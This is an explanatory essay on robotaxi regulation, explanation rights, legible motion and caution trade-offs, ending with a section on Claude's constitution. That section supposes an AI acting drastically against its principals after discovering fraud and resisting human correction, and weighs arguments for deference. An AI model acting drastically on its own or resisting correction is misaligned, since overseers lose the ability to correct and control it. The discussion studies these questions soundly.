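California already enforces its rules. A company needs one DMV permit to test cars with a driver, another to test them without a driver and a third to offer them to the public. For the third, it must certify that it has tested the cars, that they can obey traffic law and that they cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions. The DMV can later suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with its freeway order against Waymo, so the state depends less on having judged the original application correctly. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue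 a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Explanation rights in Europe

The European Union gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might provide such an account by showing how different data would have changed the result. In the terms used earlier, the court wanted the explanation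 to be faithful as well as plausible.

This GDPR right probably doesn't cover a car's manoeuvres. A robotaxi's cameras may collect personal data about a pedestrian, but braking to avoid a collision is unlike assessing someone's application. Lawyers could argue that hitting a pedestrian is a significant effect, though the GDPR's examples are online recruitment and the refusal of credit. The right would more clearly apply if a robotaxi company automatically banned a rider.

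The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, such as those about hiring, credit and welfare benefits. This right doesn't cover driving decisions, because the Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but robotaxi passengers have no right to an explanation under the Act with or without the delay.

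| Law | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Passed in 2024, full framework due in late 2027 |
| UN regulation | A similar standard, with a safety case and monitoring | Adopted, probably in force from early 2027 |
| California permits | Testing, legal driving and operation within approved limits | In force |
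| GDPR | Meaningful information about certain automated decisions | In force, but probably does not cover manoeuvres |
| EU AI Act | An explanation of certain high-risk decisions | Right does not cover vehicles |

The European rights fit the reasoning of the English citizens' juries, which valued explanations most when a person could use them. A pedestrian hit by a car may need an explanation to claim compensation, but an investigator's report would usually be more useful for that than a message from the car.

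### Passengers and investigators

Vehicle laws help investigators more than they help passengers. UN News reports that the UN rules require cars to store safety-relevant data for oversight. California requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. The UK Act provides for independent inspectors to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which would matter in a case like Cruise's.

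A passenger wants to know within seconds whether something has gone wrong, while an investigator has weeks and can rerun the software with one detail changed. Thirty seconds of data would have been plenty to show when Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg and how its classification of her kept changing. But data that show what a learned planner did may not show why it did it, so investigators may also need the exact version of the software and the company's help.

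Investigations also tend to start with a crash. When a robotaxi drove abnormally slowly with one of Deng and He's researchers on board, nobody was hurt, so officials had little reason to investigate. A passenger who wants an explanation for something like this depends on the company's customer service.

### Motion that people can read

If people will not get an explanation, engineers can at least make the system's behaviour easier to understand. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

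Predictability and legibility can conflict. If a robot reaches for a red cup that stands beside a blue one, the predictable motion is a straight line to the red cup, but at first that looks much like a reach for the blue one. A legible motion bends away from the blue cup, which takes longer but shows the goal sooner.

Dragan and colleagues model an observer who expects robots to move efficiently and so doubts any goal that would make the motion so far look wasteful. If both cups start at the same distance and seem equally likely, a simple version is

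odds that the goal is red = e^((distance to blue − distance to red) / 5)

where the distances, in centimetres, are those remaining at that moment, and the 5 reflects how strongly the observer expects efficiency. Suppose the cups are 20 cm apart, and the hand starts midway between them and 50 cm back. This is the position when it has moved 25 cm forward:

| | Distance to red | Distance to blue | Chance that the goal is red | Total path |
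|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25.5 cm | 29.2 cm | 68% | 51.0 cm |
| Path bent away from blue | 25.1 cm | 33.3 cm | 84% | 52.8 cm |

A path about 4 percent longer makes the observer much more certain. The experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

A passenger who knows the route mainly needs predictable driving, while a pedestrian who can't tell whether a car will stop needs legible driving. A car doing 30 mph could start to brake gently 194 feet from a crossing, or keep its speed and brake twice as hard from 97 feet. After 2.2 seconds, the car that brakes early has slowed to 22.5 mph, while the one that brakes late is still doing 30 and looks as if it might not stop. The gentler stop takes 2.2 seconds longer, but the car may recover some of that time if the pedestrian crosses sooner.

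Legible motion shows what a car is about to do, but not why. A passenger can see the car moving away from a bus without knowing that a pedestrian is behind the bus. Legible motion also helps little in an emergency stop, when the car has no time to signal.

### The cost of avoiding surprises

Engineers could go further and stop a system from doing things that people find strange. The designers of ACAS X did this for pilots by penalising reversed orders, apparently with little loss of safety. The loss could be much greater in a car. In the earlier example of a half-hidden shape beside a parked van, the expected harm was 5 units from braking hard and 30 from driving on. A rule against braking for anything a passenger can't see would add 25 units of expected harm to every such encounter.

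The car would do better to slow down early wherever parked vans block the view. Driving 300 feet at 20 mph instead of 30 takes about 3.4 seconds longer, but it cuts the braking distance by more than half. The car would brake hard less often, and passengers would probably understand its caution because human drivers also slow down near parked vans.

But too much caution is also a problem. Deng and He found that over-cautious driving was one of robotaxi riders' main frustrations. Some riders also missed the unwritten norms that human drivers follow. One respondent to the British government warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers to be more aggressive.

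Copying human drivers would make cars more familiar, but many human drivers speed. The British draft sensibly suggests that any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Human-like driving could also lead people to trust the car too much in the unusual situations where it is least like a human driver. Someone who sees a car merge and give way as a person would may assume that it also understands cones and police officers as a person would.

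### When an AI may know better

The same problem arises for other AI systems that may have better evidence than the people overseeing them. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its language model Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. One of its central ideas is that people should be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they have, even where Claude may have better evidence.

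Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude's Constitution*, give the example of a model that discovers signs of a massive fraud while working for a company. They want it to raise concerns or decline to continue, and to avoid acting drastically on its own. The model may lack context, or someone may have staged the evidence to provoke it. Even if it is right, people can't yet verify that its values and abilities are good enough for it to act alone, much as a passenger can't tell a justified stop from a malfunction.

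Their argument for accepting human correction compares four cases:

| | The model's values are good | The model's values are bad |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts human correction | Very little is lost | People can prevent a disaster |
| It resists human correction | Things may go well, but by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

Developers have to choose a policy without knowing whether the model's values are good or bad. Suppose that accepting correction causes a loss of 1 unit if the values are good and prevents a loss of 1,000 if they are bad. Accepting correction is then worthwhile if the chance of bad values is above about 0.1 percent. If the loss with good values were 100 units instead, the chance would have to be above about 9 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a good model loses little by deferring.

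The main objection is that restraint can sacrifice real benefits. A model that rightly detects a fraud but only declines to help may leave thousands of victims unprotected. Askell and colleagues accept that they may impose restrictions they would regret if they could verify the model's trustworthiness. In their view, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack, because they value predictability more than getting every extreme case right. They plan to allow more autonomy as direct checks and a track record give people better reason to trust the model.

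The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, objects in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution directs the model without assuring users that they will be protected or giving them a way to object if they are not. Anthropic argues in *Claude’s new constitution* that publishing the document lets people distinguish intended from unintended behaviour. That is useful, but a safety case would also have to include evidence of how often the model behaves as intended.

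Restraint is less obvious for a car, because braking can itself cause a crash. But the reasoning applies well to closed lanes. A car should stay out of a lane closed off by cones even if its sensors show it is empty, because road crews can't check the car's calculation and could die if it is wrong. Under this rule, the car will sometimes wait behind cones that somebody forgot to remove. Slowing down for feet visible under a bus is different, since a mistake usually delays the car by only a few seconds.

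Engineers can measure how often such a rule restricts the car unnecessarily by having the software record what it would have done without the rule, then checking whether that would have been safe. A long run of correct decisions would be a reason to relax the rule, and engineers could gather this evidence without testing those decisions on people.
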